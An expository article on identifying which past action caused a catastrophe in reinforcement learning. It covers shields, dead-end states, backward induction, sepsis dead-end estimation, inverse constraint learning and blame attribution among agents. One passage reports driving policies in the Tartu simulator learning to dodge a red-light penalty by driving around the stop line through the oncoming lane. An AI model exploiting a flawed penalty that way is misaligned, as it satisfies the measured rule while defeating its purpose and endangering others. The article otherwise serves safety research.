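# Identifying which past action caused a failure in reinforcement learning

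## Forbidding the action that caused a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it to board games, energy management, stratospheric balloons and cars. Many of the agent's errors are harmless, but some end in a catastrophe, an outcome such as a collision that must not happen even once. The obvious remedy is to forbid the action that caused the catastrophe, which requires a person or an algorithm to identify that action. The agent may have taken it many decisions earlier.

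Suppose a car that has learned to drive in this way hits a stationary bus. It was traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) down a street too narrow for it to steer around anything. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 4 meters per second every second, so it needed about 28 meters to stop. It began to brake 20 meters from the bus, braked as hard as it could for 1.7 seconds, and hit the bus at about 8 meters per second. The problem is to find a rule that would prevent this from happening again.

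### How a car learns to drive

Any such rule has to refer to the states and actions that the learning program works with. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, for example, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a driving program that learned entirely in simulation, on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to deploy it. The simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which lists the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the 200 nearest pieces of road line, the car's own size and speed, and the next two points on its route. (Strictly, this is an observation, because it doesn't include everything around the car. The difference matters when, for example, a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van.) The program then chooses an *action*, which combines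 one of seven accelerations, from −4 to +4 meters per second squared, with one of 13 steering angles, giving 91 possible actions.

The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In the Tartu system, it is a neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers that gives each action a probability. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Runs in the Tartu simulator last 20, 30 or 40 seconds at ten steps per second, so a full trajectory has 200 to 400 steps. If the imaginary car hit the bus 25 seconds after setting off, its trajectory contains 250 states and 250 actions.

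After each step the program also receives a *reward*, a single number. In the Tartu system, a car earns 0.25 for each point it reaches on its route and smaller amounts for keeping to its lane and moving along. At the strictest setting, hitting another vehicle subtracts 1 plus a tenth of the car's speed in meters per second. The collision with the bus would therefore subtract about 1.8, a little more than the car earns for reaching seven route points.

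Training pushes the policy toward actions that bring a high total reward over the rest of the run, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The total from a given step is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at that step and r₁ is the reward at the next. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) trained a driving policy on recorded traffic with a discount factor of 0.99 and tried it on a real truck. At ten steps a second, the penalty for a crash keeps 90 percent of its weight if the crash is one second ahead, 37 percent if it is ten seconds ahead, and 5 percent if it is thirty seconds ahead. Training therefore barely penalizes an early decision that led to a crash half a minute later.

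### Unsafe actions and shields

With this kind of reward, a crash is one penalty among others, and enough route points can outweigh it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) set a stricter standard in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*. A learning car may try wasteful accelerations and poor lane positions and improve gradually, but once it has rear-ended another car, neither it nor any other car in its fleet should make the same mistake again.

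To state this precisely, they add a safety label, L(s, a), to the usual description of the task. The label is 1 if taking action a in state s is safe and 0 if it is not. A pair labeled 0 is a *catastrophic state-action pair*. The label applies to the pair because the same action can be safe in one state and catastrophic in another. Holding a speed of 15 meters per second is safe on an empty street but unsafe with the bus 28 meters ahead. A rule against holding that speed anywhere would leave the car unable to drive normally.

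The device that enforces such labels is a *shield*, a filter between the policy and the controls. It checks each action that the policy might take and removes the unsafe ones before the car can carry them out. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In the notation of Shperberg and colleagues, a shield is a function S(s, a) that equals 1 for an action it lets through and 0 for one it removes. The policy π then becomes

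π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of the actions that survive, so that the new probabilities again add up to 1. Suppose that at the last moment when full braking would still save the car, the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to holding speed, 0.3 to gentle braking and 0.2 to full braking. A correct shield removes the first two. Z is then 0.2, and the car brakes fully with certainty. If the shield removes every action, a default policy takes over, for instance one that does nothing, which for a moving car is hardly a safe choice.

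The difficulty is that S may not match L. L records which pairs are actually unsafe, while S records which pairs the shield's builder believes are unsafe. The car can crash if S allows a pair whose true label is 0, and it loses a safe option, possibly its best one, if S removes a pair whose true label is 1. A shield doesn't need access to the learning algorithm's internals, because it monitors only the algorithm's inputs and outputs. It does need an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats this requirement as the method's main drawback but also as unavoidable, because the allowed actions can't depend on the state unless something specifies how.

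### The outcome and its cause

After a crash, the builder of a shield wants to add the state-action pair that caused it to the list of unsafe pairs, but detecting a collision doesn't identify that pair. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), copies of one policy drive the vehicles in thousands of recorded traffic scenes, and the simulator registers a collision whenever the rectangles around two vehicles touch. This test was enough to find that, on average, 0.44 percent of the vehicles in a scene collided across 10,000 scenes the policy had not been trained on, but not to determine why.

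Researchers still examine failures by hand to learn why they happened. Sisask and colleagues also scored failures automatically, but they went through 56 of the failures from one set of tests themselves to find out what caused them. In 18 percent, the car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it. In 14 percent, it turned away from the edge too sharply and hit it with its rear end. In 13 percent, it left too little room while passing another vehicle, in 14 percent it ran into a vehicle that braked, and in 11 percent it moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit there. Another 20 percent happened because the simulator placed another vehicle directly in front of the car or inside it.

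An engineer can use the finding that a car crashed because it habitually drove too close to the edge, but a shield, which forbids specific actions, can't easily use it. The habit lasts for dozens of steps, and no single step stands out as the one to forbid. In the cases where another vehicle appeared suddenly, there may be no action to forbid.

Even when the cause is identified correctly, the rule against it can be too narrow. The Tartu simulator penalized cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies and attributed about 16 percent to this maneuver.

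The *root-cause action* is the action, taken in a particular state, that led to the catastrophe. Papers also call it the mistake or the catastrophic action, but the latter term can be confusing. Shperberg, Liu and Stone give rear-ending the car in front as their example of a catastrophic action, but a learning car chooses accelerations and steering angles, and a collision results from some sequence of those choices.

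They do distinguish a crash from the mistake that caused it. They note that a crash readily marks the final step of a run as unsafe, and that the hard part is identifying "which action, from which state, was the root cause of the car's accident". Their first experiments avoid this problem by assuming that the agent learns the label of each action as soon as it has acted. A follow-up paper, *A Rule-Based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022), drops that assumption. In that paper, the car receives a single extra bit after each step, which is 1 if an unsafe outcome has just occurred and 0 otherwise. The bit does not identify the mistake, which may have come many steps earlier.

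### An old problem in a stricter form

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the general difficulty using the examples of playing chess or checkers and writing a computer program. Each ends in clear success or failure, and that result depends on an enormous number of separate decisions. Minsky called the problem of dividing the credit among them the credit-assignment problem. The simplest solution would be to give each of a million decisions one-millionth of the credit, but he thought this workable only in machines whose decisions hardly depend on one another, and which are therefore weak at solving problems. He cited a program that tried to learn to write very short programs by reinforcing the individual instructions in the ones that worked. On extremely simple tasks, it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

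Researchers still call this problem credit assignment. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect half a dozen later phrasings of Minsky's question and define the task as estimating, from experience, how much influence an action has on an outcome. They explain that this is hard because most real tasks take a long time and feedback arrives late, with little indication of which actions earned it, as in the example of the crashed car. The outcome can be good or bad, so blaming an action for a crash means assigning it negative credit.

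Finding the action that caused a car's crash is a harder special case of credit assignment. A chess program can separate good moves from bad by averaging over many thousands of games, but a ban is supposed to work after one crash. A learning algorithm can also assign credit in degrees and improve a rough estimate over time, whereas a shield either allows an action or removes it. If it removes the wrong one, the car can repeat the mistake and has lost a harmless option.

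### Four simple rules

Someone who has to do something about the bus today, without a full theory of causes, might reach for one of four simple rules.

The quickest rule is to *ban the last action*. The car may not repeat, in the same state, the action it took just before the impact. An engineer needs only the last line of the record to write this rule. In the bus crash, that line shows the car braking as hard as it can, less than a meter from the bus, so the rule would forbid braking that hard there.

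A more cautious engineer might *ban every action in the trajectory*, reasoning that the cause must be among them. This requires the whole record and a decision about where the run began, but no judgment about which step mattered. In the bus example, this bans 250 state-action pairs, including the one from when the car first pulled away.

Reinforcement learning systems usually punish the outcome. All the actions stay available, the crash carries a negative reward, and the learning algorithm is meant to make whatever led to the crash less likely. The engineer needs a way to detect the crash and a number for how bad it is. Systems differ in which steps they penalize. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes only the step of the collision, since the simulator then removes the vehicles involved. Selim and colleagues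 score driving in blocks of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. If a collision or a large departure from the road occurs anywhere in a block, the whole block scores −5, whichever step was at fault. A block that ended with the bus crash would cover all 17 or so steps of braking and about 15 steps before them, when the car was still holding its speed.

The last possibility is to *forbid the outcome itself* rather than any action. Engineers can write "never reach a state with a collision" in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen over time, and the original kind of shield starts from such statements. Enforcing the rule, though, requires working out whether each action the car might take leads to a collision later. Shperberg and colleagues remark in their follow-up paper that the rule is simple to write for driving but that checking each action against it is computationally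 intractable. In the bus case, the check would have had to reject holding speed more than two seconds before the impact, while the road directly in front of the car was still clear.

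## Why the last action before a crash is often not the cause

Two of the four simple rules ban particular actions. One bans the last action before the crash, and the other bans every action in the run. Whether they work depends on where in the run the mistake occurred. This is easiest to determine in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

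Shperberg and colleagues give an example in which the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on up to sₙ form a chain. In each state before sₙ, the agent can choose action 1 or action 2, and both take it to the next state. Arriving in sₙ is the catastrophe. A collision detector registers only the last step, from sₙ₋₁ to sₙ, but the mistake was whichever action took the agent into s₁, because after that it could not avoid sₙ. If n is 10, the agent takes nine more actions after the mistake before it reaches s₁₀.

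Once a car is too close to a wall to stop or swerve, the driving program still chooses an acceleration and steering angle ten times a second, but every choice leads to a crash.

### Dead-end states

The states s₁ to s₉ are *dead-end states*, meaning that the catastrophe follows from each of them whatever the agent does. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues studied such states in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) because they slow learning. An agent that has entered one keeps acting, sometimes for a long time, before it fails. In their conference slides, Fatemi and colleagues point out that the agent receives a signal when it enters the final failure but can't count on one when it enters a dead end, which may happen far earlier. Control theorists use other terms for such states, such as *unviable* in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025).

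Anyone who knows exactly how the world responds to each action can find all the dead-end states by *backward induction*:

1. Put every failure state in a set D.
2. Find the states outside D in which every available action leads into D, and add them.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In the chain, step 1 puts s₁₀ in D. The first pass of step 2 adds s₉, the next adds s₈, and the ninth adds s₁. The tenth pass checks s₀, the state before s₁. If any action there leads outside D, s₀ stays out and the procedure stops. Otherwise, s₀ is also a dead end, and the mistake came earlier.

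The root-cause action is the one that takes the agent from a state outside D to a state inside it. Any run that starts outside D and ends in the catastrophe must contain such an action. If each state is marked 0 outside D and 1 inside, the first mark is 0 and the last is 1, so the marks must switch somewhere. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses this argument in a proof. In a deterministic world the marks switch only once, because no action leads out of D. A run that starts inside D has no root-cause action. This happened in the Tartu tests when the simulator placed another vehicle directly in front of the car.

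Decisions that merely came before the mistake drop out under this definition. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, describe a driving policy that accelerates toward a wall 27 steps after turning a corner. Left to itself, this policy will crash from the corner onward. But a better driver who took over after the corner would have been fine, so turning the corner was not the mistake. They call the pair that crosses from safe to unsafe a *fault*, and they looked for faults in runs where neural-network policies had failed at planning and control problems, such as moving a truck along a line or balancing a pole. Their best algorithm, which works through each failed run from the end backward, found at least one fault in 86 percent of the runs and almost always exactly one. (Some of the problems involve chance, which allows more than one.)

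The corner example also shows that whether a state counts as unsafe depends on who is assumed to be driving. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, think earlier methods were too cautious because they judged a state by what the agent's own policy would do from there. By that standard, every state after the corner is unsafe. They instead judge states using a second policy, which they train only to stay safe, ignoring the reward.

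The work in backward induction grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but that number can be enormous. On Schmalz and Jain's problems, which had up to 80 integer variables, the procedure ran out of memory while still listing the failure states. An algorithm that checks one state at a time did better. It starts with a policy, searches for a way that policy could fail, and changes it where necessary until it finds either a safe policy or a proof that none exists. It settled almost all their problems within a second. To find the mistake in one failed run, it is therefore enough to test the states along that run without mapping all of D, much as Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backward from the crash. Either way, the method needs a model or simulator that correctly predicts the consequences of untried actions.

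### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a program is driving a car at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle, on a road too narrow to steer around it. The brakes can slow the car by 5 meters per second every second. Stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so the car needs 400/10 = 40 meters to stop. The program makes ten decisions a second, so at this speed the car travels 2 meters between decisions.

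If the car holds its speed all the way to the obstacle, the last decision that could have saved it comes at 42 meters, where full braking would stop it 2 meters short. Full braking at 40 meters would bring it to rest just touching the obstacle, which counts as a collision in simulators that register any contact. Holding speed at 42 meters is therefore the root-cause action, and the point of no return follows it. The program makes 20 more decisions, one every 2 meters from 40 meters down to 2, and none of them could have prevented the crash.

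They could have made it less severe, however:

| Distance at which full braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 42 m | no impact |
| 40 m | 0 m/s (touches) |
| 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 20 m | 14 m/s |
| 10 m | 17 m/s |
| never | 20 m/s |

Braking at 30 meters halves the impact speed and cuts the energy of the impact to a quarter. The set D doesn't reflect this because it depends only on whether the car crashes. A designer can account for severity by redefining the catastrophe, for example as any impact above 5 meters per second. The point of no return then moves to 37.5 meters, and the root-cause action becomes holding speed at 38 meters. The root-cause action for the same crash therefore depends on the level of harm the designer wants to rule out.

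Because late braking still reduces the harm, a car's shield should default to hard braking in dead-end states.

*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) finds the states where the choice of action matters without searching backward. For each state, it takes the agent's estimate of the total future reward after each action and computes the variance of these estimates. In a maze with a column of cliffs and a single gap, the variance was highest in the gap. In the video game Breakout, where the player has to keep a ball from falling, the variance was high in frames where the paddle had to move toward the ball, but not in a frame where the paddle was already certain to hit it. By the same logic, the variance in a dead-end state should be zero if all crashes carry the same penalty. If faster crashes are penalized more, as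 in the Tartu reward, the variance stays positive after the point of no return, so the measure alone no longer shows where that point was. The measure also identifies states, not actions, and an agent passes through many of these states without making a mistake.

Now suppose that the obstacle stands around a bend and the driver can see only 30 meters ahead. By the time it comes into view, the car is already a dead-end case. Backward induction over the full state, which includes the hidden obstacle, still gives holding speed at 42 meters as the root-cause action. That is correct and of no use to the driver, because at 42 meters the road looked the same as an empty one. The decision that the driver could have made differently was how fast to enter the bend. At 15 meters per second the car stops in 22.5 meters, with 7.5 to spare, and the highest speed from which it can stop within 30 meters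 is about 17 meters per second. A ban that prevents this crash has to cover driving at 20 meters per second wherever the view is that short, whether or not anything is there. (Safe-distance formulas set limits of this kind in advance.)

A person watching the car has to act as early as the program does. Taking over at 30 meters is too late, because a late correction works only if the crash is *locally avoidable*, meaning that it can still be prevented just before it happens.

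### What the two bans do

Banning the last action works when the state before the catastrophe was not a dead end. Shperberg and colleagues tested their shield in LavaGrid, a grid of tiles that an agent has to cross, some of which may be lava. Stepping into lava ends the run, and that step is also the mistake, since the agent could have gone another way from the previous tile. Their agent stores each such step in a table of actions to avoid. It never repeated a mistake, while every algorithm they compared it with repeated at least one within the first 200 runs. A rule that banned the last action would have produced the same table.

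The chain is different. With n = 10, suppose the shield bans the last state-action pair after each crash. It also treats a state with no permitted actions left as a failure, so the next ban falls on the action that led there. The first two crashes remove both actions in s₉, and the next two close s₈ in the same way. Closing all nine states takes 18 crashes, and only after the 19th does the shield ban the action that led into s₁. The rule eventually works because it carries out backward induction, but each step requires a crash. If the shield didn't treat empty states as failures, it would never get past s₉. Once both actions there were banned, the default policy would take over and the agent would crash every time.

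The rule would need even more crashes for a car. The Tartu program has 91 actions, and the car in the braking example passes through 20 dead-end states. Even if all 91 actions led to the same next state, which they don't, the rule would need 1,820 crashes to ban every action in those states and one more to ban the mistake itself. Some of the early bans would also do harm. After the bus crash, for example, banning full braking would force the next car in that position to brake less hard and hit at a higher speed.

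Speeds and positions vary continuously, so a car almost never returns to the exact state in which it crashed, and a table of banned state-action pairs almost never applies. Shperberg and colleagues mention a trained classifier as an alternative. It can extend a ban to similar states, but it can also ban safe actions or allow an old mistake.

Banning every action in the trajectory bans the root-cause action after a single crash, provided that the run started outside D. But if the agent made 200 decisions before it entered s₁, the rule also bans up to 199 harmless state-action pairs. The nine bans inside the chain do no harm, since no action there helps. Bans on harmless actions accumulate at the start, which every run passes through. If all runs begin in the same state and that state has two actions, two crashes can be enough to ban both, leaving the agent with no allowed action.

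One way to narrow the list is to compare the crash with runs that ended safely. In a deterministic world, an action that crosses into D always leads to the catastrophe, so any state-action pair that also occurs in a complete, safe run can be ruled out. The remaining pairs include the mistake, but also any harmless ones that happen not to appear in a safe run. Methods that estimate dead ends from recorded data have the same difficulty.

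### Estimating dead ends from hospital records

A *medical dead end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Doctors can't compute these states by backward induction because no exact model of a sick patient exists. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate them from the records of an intensive care unit.

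Their method trains two neural networks on the recorded treatments. The first gets a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the second gets +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 1, so a death counts the same however far ahead it is. If the first network learned perfectly, its value Q_D(s, a) for treatment a in state s would be the negative of the probability that the patient dies even if every later treatment is the best one available. The state is a dead end if and only if this probability is 1 for every treatment. This is backward induction with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The value −1 spreads back from the deaths, but a state gets that value only when every treatment there has it.

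The method also restricts treatments less strictly than a shield does. The probability of choosing treatment a in state s should be at most 1 + Q_D(s, a), so if a treatment leads to death or a dead end 80 percent of the time, doctors should choose it at most 20 percent of the time.

The records covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each state summarized the patient's history in steps of four hours. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The test set was a fifth of the patients. Forty-eight hours before death, the method placed 2.7 percent of the test patients who died on a dead-end trajectory, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. At 24 hours, it marked as detrimental more than 12 percent of the treatments these patients received, with a false-positive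 rate of 0.6 percent. Among those who died, 32.6 percent stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of the survivors.

These figures show that the flags are associated with death, but not that the flagged states were dead ends. A red flag appeared when the median estimate over the 25 treatments was −0.25 or lower on the first network and 0.75 or lower on the second. For a real dead end, perfect networks would give −1 and 0. The looser thresholds allow for errors in the networks, but they also catch patients who are merely at high risk, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a dead end in the mathematical sense. Any flagged patient who survived shows that a flag can be wrong. When a flagged patient died, nobody can test whether another treatment would have saved them.

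The study comes closest to finding a root cause in its analysis of the hours before the first flag. The researchers aligned the records of 77 survivors and 74 patients who died at the time of each patient's first flag, and found that the estimates had started to fall four to eight hours earlier. The treatments given in those hours also scored well below the best five of the 25 treatments. The researchers take this as a sign that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have played a part. But the scores of the alternatives come from the same networks, and they are guesses for treatments that doctors seldom gave to such patients.

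*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends this method. The new version estimates the whole range of possible outcomes for each treatment and judges the treatment by the average of the worst ones, for example the worst tenth. In the records of 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer version of the database, it raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the older method. It also better distinguished patients who died from survivors, scoring 0.79 against the older method's 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier warning gives doctors more time, but it doesn't show that the dead end began earlier, since a more pessimistic estimate will cross any threshold sooner. The paper makes no causal claims about individual treatments.

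Such estimates depend on having successes in the data. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which the network learned only from falls and classified every state as unsafe. Each state's estimate was copied from the state that followed it, and only the falls had fixed values, so nothing moved any estimate toward "safe". In the hospital data, patients who recovered provide the fixed "safe" values.

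Engineers can also learn a model of a robot's movements and search it for dead ends. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter this way. The filter treats regions where the model is uncertain as failures, and the area it permits grows as the robot collects more data. In simulations of a cart with a pole and a two-legged walker, failures during training fell at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. However, the filter depends on the model's accuracy and looks ahead only a limited time.

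### Learning the boundary from drivers who never crash

An algorithm can even learn where the dead ends are without seeing any failures. In *inverse constraint learning*, it receives recordings of an expert who always stays safe, along with the reward the expert was pursuing, and infers what the expert was avoiding. If a driver crossing a forest keeps taking a detour where the direct line would be quicker, there is probably a tree in the way. One would expect the algorithm to learn where the trees are.

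Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which hitting a tree is inevitable, not only those where the crash has already happened. Control engineers call this set, which consists of the dead-end states D and the failure states, a *backward reachable tube*.

A driver who must never hit a tree has the same best routes as one who must never enter a state from which a hit is inevitable. The first driver never enters such a state because doing so would lead to a hit, and the second never hits a tree because the states they must avoid include the trees. Recordings of safe driving therefore can't show which rule the driver was following.

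In the second step, the algorithm trains a learner with no constraint but with enough built-in randomness that it occasionally visits every state. It then scores each state by the logarithm of how often the learner visits it divided by how often the expert does. The expert never visits dead-end states or failures, so their scores are infinite. All other scores are finite, as long as the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally.

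That last condition is strong, because real experts don't visit every safe state. Recordings from many different tasks help because together they cover more of the safe states. But a harmless state that nobody visited still looks the same as a deadly one. The same problem arises when safe runs are used to shorten the list of banned actions.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction sharply, and the other had less than half that control. They recorded about 200 safe drives for each, ran the learning algorithm, and compared its output with the dead-end states that a numerical solver had computed on a fine grid. For both cars, the algorithm's output looked similar to the solver's, and the researchers attribute the errors to states the recordings didn't cover. The agile car's dead-end region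 was hardly larger than the obstacle. Earlier work often used agile vehicles, and the researchers think this is why people assumed that the method finds the obstacle itself.

This mostly helps someone building a shield. A boundary learned in this way already includes the point of no return, so the shield only has to reject actions that cross it and doesn't need to look many steps ahead. But the boundary depends on the vehicle that produced the recordings. If the brakes in the earlier example were half as strong, the stopping distance from 20 meters per second would be 80 meters instead of 40. A shield learned from cars with the weak brakes would make a car with good brakes slow down long before it had to. Qadri and colleagues derive this kind of excess caution for transfers from a less agile vehicle to a more agile one. They suggest learning a boundary from each of several vehicles and keeping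 only the states that all of them avoid, which should come close to the obstacle itself. Transfer in the other direction is more dangerous, because a shield learned from cars with good brakes would let a car with weak brakes hold its speed until 42 meters from the obstacle, almost 40 meters past the last point where it could have stopped in time.

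## When chance, hidden information or several agents share the cause

Backward induction can find a single root-cause action in a deterministic world with only one agent. When a self-driving car is on a real road, a pedestrian may or may not step out, other drivers make their own choices, and the car's sensors miss some relevant information. The risk of a crash then rises in stages, and some of those increases aren't caused by the car's actions.

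### Dividing a crash between actions and luck

Let V(s) be the lowest probability of catastrophe that any policy could achieve from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the lowest probability achievable after the agent takes action a in s. The agent can pick the least risky action, so V(s) is the smallest Q(s, a) over the actions available in s. Chance determines the next state, so Q(s, a) is the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Once the catastrophe has happened, V is 1.

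Take a run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, up to a final state s_T in which the catastrophe has happened. Each step changes the lowest achievable risk by V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Adding up these changes gives 1 − V(s₀), because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Adding and subtracting Q(sₜ, aₜ) splits each change in two:

V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

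Summing over the whole run gives

1 − V(s₀) = Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

The first sum contains the *action terms*. Each is the risk the agent added by not choosing the safest action, so it is never negative. The second sum contains the *luck terms*, which measure how much worse the next state was than the average. They can be positive or negative, and they average zero over many runs.

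Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a trip that began with a lowest achievable risk of 0.01:

| Event | Lowest achievable risk afterwards | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives fast | 0.05 | +0.04 | action |
| A pedestrian steps out | 0.60 | +0.55 | luck |
| The car brakes late | 0.90 | +0.30 | action |
| The road proves to be wet | 1 | +0.10 | luck |

The car's actions account for 0.34 of the rise and luck for 0.65, which together make 0.99, or 1 − 0.01. In a deterministic world, V is always 0 or 1 and there is no luck, so only the root-cause action's term equals 1. Here no action takes the risk from 0 to 1. A shield can't ban every action with a positive term, because that would leave only the safest action in every state, so the designer has to decide how much added risk to tolerate.

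The action with the largest term in one crash may not be the most dangerous habit. Suppose a car on this street can only crash if a pedestrian steps out. A risk of 0.05 after driving fast then means a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 12. Over 1,200 trips, a car that always drives fast and brakes late meets 100 pedestrians and hits 90 of them. If it braked as well as possible, it would hit 60, and if it also drove slowly, it would hit 12. Better braking prevents 30 collisions and lower speed prevents another 48, although late braking has by far the larger term in the record of the crash. A shield that tolerated up to 0.1 of added risk per action would block late braking but allow fast driving.

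Pan and Schölkopf (2024) published an identity of this form for rewards in *Skill or Luck?*. In their example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Both choices of numbers had the same expected value, so the win was luck. They treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second agent called nature, and split the total reward into an average, the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of nature's moves.

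However, their average is what the agent's own policy usually achieves, and this changes the result. If the car in the example always drives fast and brakes late, its usual risk is 90 in 1,200, or 0.075. Neither action departs from its habits, so both action terms are zero and luck accounts for the other 0.925. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes the same split for programs that write software, and also cautions that it compares a step with what the agent would typically have done, not with the best action. That comparison can help an agent improve on its habits, but deciding which action to forbid requires the lowest achievable risk as the baseline.

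### Two errors before one failure

The record of a single crash is not enough to determine V and Q. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little we can infer from such a record. If a run contains two errors and ends in failure, either error alone may have been enough to cause the failure, or the failure may have required both. The record looks the same in both cases, but correcting the first error prevents the failure only if both were necessary.

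Under the *but-for test*, which is standard in law, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The test works when both errors were necessary, since removing either one prevents the failure. When either error alone was enough, neither counts as a cause. The test also fails in a well-known example that Halpern (2015) discusses in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, although most people would call it the cause.

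Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, developed a definition that agrees with most people here. It describes the situation by variables and by equations that fix each variable from the others. In the 2015 version, a candidate is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if these keep their actual values and the candidate changes, the outcome does not happen.
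3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, the variables include whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, because the bottle was already broken. If we hold that fact fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of fixed variables makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. But if the model leaves out who hit the bottle, it treats the two throws identically. The answer therefore depends on the variables chosen for the model, and Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

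*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree. It uses an earlier version of the definition, which also allows other variables to take values they did not have. An action's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of such changes needed to make the outcome depend on that action. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides before one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

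These rules give different answers for the two errors. The table assumes that nothing is random and that the agent could still have avoided the second error after making the first.

| Rule | Either error was enough | Both errors were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Action that enters a dead-end state | the first error | the second error |
| But-for test | neither | each error |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | the two errors together | each error |
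| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Equal shares | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Diao and colleagues use the last rule, which they call a neutral convention, because one run can't identify what each decision contributed.

When an engineer is deciding which actions to ban, the difference between the columns matters more than the shares. If both errors were necessary, banning either one prevents a repeat, and the engineer can keep whichever action is more useful. If either was enough, the engineer has to ban both, because banning only the first error, the root-cause action in that column, still lets the agent crash by making the second error alone. With a simulator, the engineer can correct one error and run the rest again to see whether the agent still crashes, but n errors give 2ⁿ combinations to try.

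### Several agents

The two errors may belong to different agents. Suppose two self-driving cars meet on a single-lane road and collide. If the road has passing bays, either car could have prevented the crash by pulling into one. If it has none, perhaps both cars would have had to brake to prevent it.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared five ways of dividing blame among cooperating agents. They start from the total loss, meaning the difference between the best reward the agents could jointly expect and the reward they expect from their actual policies. They also compute, for every group of agents, how much the result would improve if only that group switched to its best policies. If the collision is certain under the cars' actual policies and costs 1, the five methods give each car the following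 blame:

| Method | How it assigns blame | Either car could prevent the crash | Only both together could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | what the agent could have gained by changing alone | 1 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | as much total blame as possible, with no group blamed for more than it could have gained | any split of 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | the agent's average added gain over all orders in which agents might change | 1/2 | 1/2 |
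| Banzhaf index | the same, with equal weight for every group | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average participation | an equal split of each group's gain among the members who matter, averaged over groups | 1/2 | 1/6 |

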